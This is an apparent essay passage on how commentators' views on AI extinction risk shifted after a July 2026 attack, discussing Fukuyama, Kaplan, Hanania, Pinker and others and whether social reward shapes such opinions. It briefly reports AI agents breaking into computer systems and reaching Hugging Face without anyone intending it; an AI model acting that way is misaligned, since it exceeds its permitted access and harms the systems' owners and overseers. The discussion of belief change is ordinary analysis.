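Individual cases give more detail than polls, though people who publish their change of mind aren't typical. Some of the best-known converts of 2026 had started to change their views before the July attack. According to thezvi, Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction from reading Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which prepared him to react when the news came. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one of them, and about six came through the room to ask how much time was left.

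The *Persuasion* essay on regulation is apparently by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The essay already called for thought about a specialised AI regulator in June, so the attack on Hugging Face can't have persuaded him. He argues that supporters of regulation had been unable to say clearly what harm it would prevent, but that they now could, because new models were able to break into computer systems. This is close to what Yudkowsky asked of a belief, since a general worry now had consequences that people could observe. But the worry was about computer security, so the essay doesn't show that he had come to believe AI may kill everyone.

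Others considered the attack and were not much moved. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who thinks that something like AGI may already exist but calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people take from films, and about as likely as an alien landing. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, accepts that there are reasons for concern but compares the recent incidents to crash tests on cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes. He argues that such tests show little about the cars people drive. He also expects the dangers of a new technology to appear early, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, which gives people time to respond.

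Neither response is evidence of bad faith. Somebody who put the chance that AI is dangerous at 2%, and thought such an attack three times as likely if it is as if it isn't, should now put that chance at about 6% and would still sound like a sceptic. Hanania's point about safeguards is an argument for a smaller increase. The guests on Fridman's podcast disagreed over the same kind of claim about causes, and one could reply to Hanania that nobody meant the agents to reach Hugging Face at all.

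People who change their minds slowly look worse when their earlier views are on public record. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting, at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. By Alexander's account, Pinker replies that intelligence isn't a single quantity that grows from animals to humans to machines, and that every mind is good at some problems, bad at others, and able to learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this is enough for his argument.

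Pinker may sincerely believe this. His claim is about what intelligence is, so better models don't directly refute it. But Hanson lists slowness to revise a public position as a sign of loyalty or pride, and Pinker has defended this one for years before a large audience. Alexander isn't a neutral judge of Pinker's motives, since he tells Pinker that he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage.

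People also moved the other way. *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes about a decade of treating superintelligence as the greatest threat to humanity. Its writer had read Bostrom's book on the subject when it came out and "adopted the rationalist and EA picture almost by default". The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity later persuaded the writer that the usual argument was fundamentally wrong. Adopting a picture by default could mean trusting its authors or fitting in with its admirers. But the writer gave it up after reading a different thinker and announced the change to the people most likely to be disappointed, which suggests that by then, at least, the desire for approval wasn't determining the writer's position.

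Shin, an editorial writer at a South Korean newspaper, found both the sceptics and the reports on the attack persuasive. He wonders why he finds certain texts more persuasive, a question few of the others ask.

### Whether anyone has varied the reward

None of the studies described here varied who would see a person's opinion about AI or what that person would gain by expressing it. Field's participants answered a confidential survey and Fridman's guests spoke to a huge audience, but they were different people answering different questions, so comparing them would not show the audience's effect. Field varied only the content of the passages people read. The studies can therefore show that certain positions on AI loosely go together, and that the experts who hold them work in partly separate circles and argue mainly about causes and forecasts. Social reward and deference would both produce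 this pattern, and honest disagreement could produce most of it too.

Leaving an AI company is the closest thing to a change in reward. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about their personal views on existential risk. thezvi says that such interviews mostly come from former employees because companies discourage current ones from talking, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that if companies wanted to advertise their products with talk of extinction, they would be unlikely to silence the employees most willing to talk about it. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google while his team was designing faster and cheaper AI chips, also did not say publicly that AI was progressing too fast until he was leaving.

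If thezvi is right, the pressure discourages expressing fear, so social reward can't explain why these employees are afraid, though it may explain why some of their colleagues aren't. But people who leave over safety were probably already among the most worried, so we can't measure the effect of the pressure by comparing them with those who stay.
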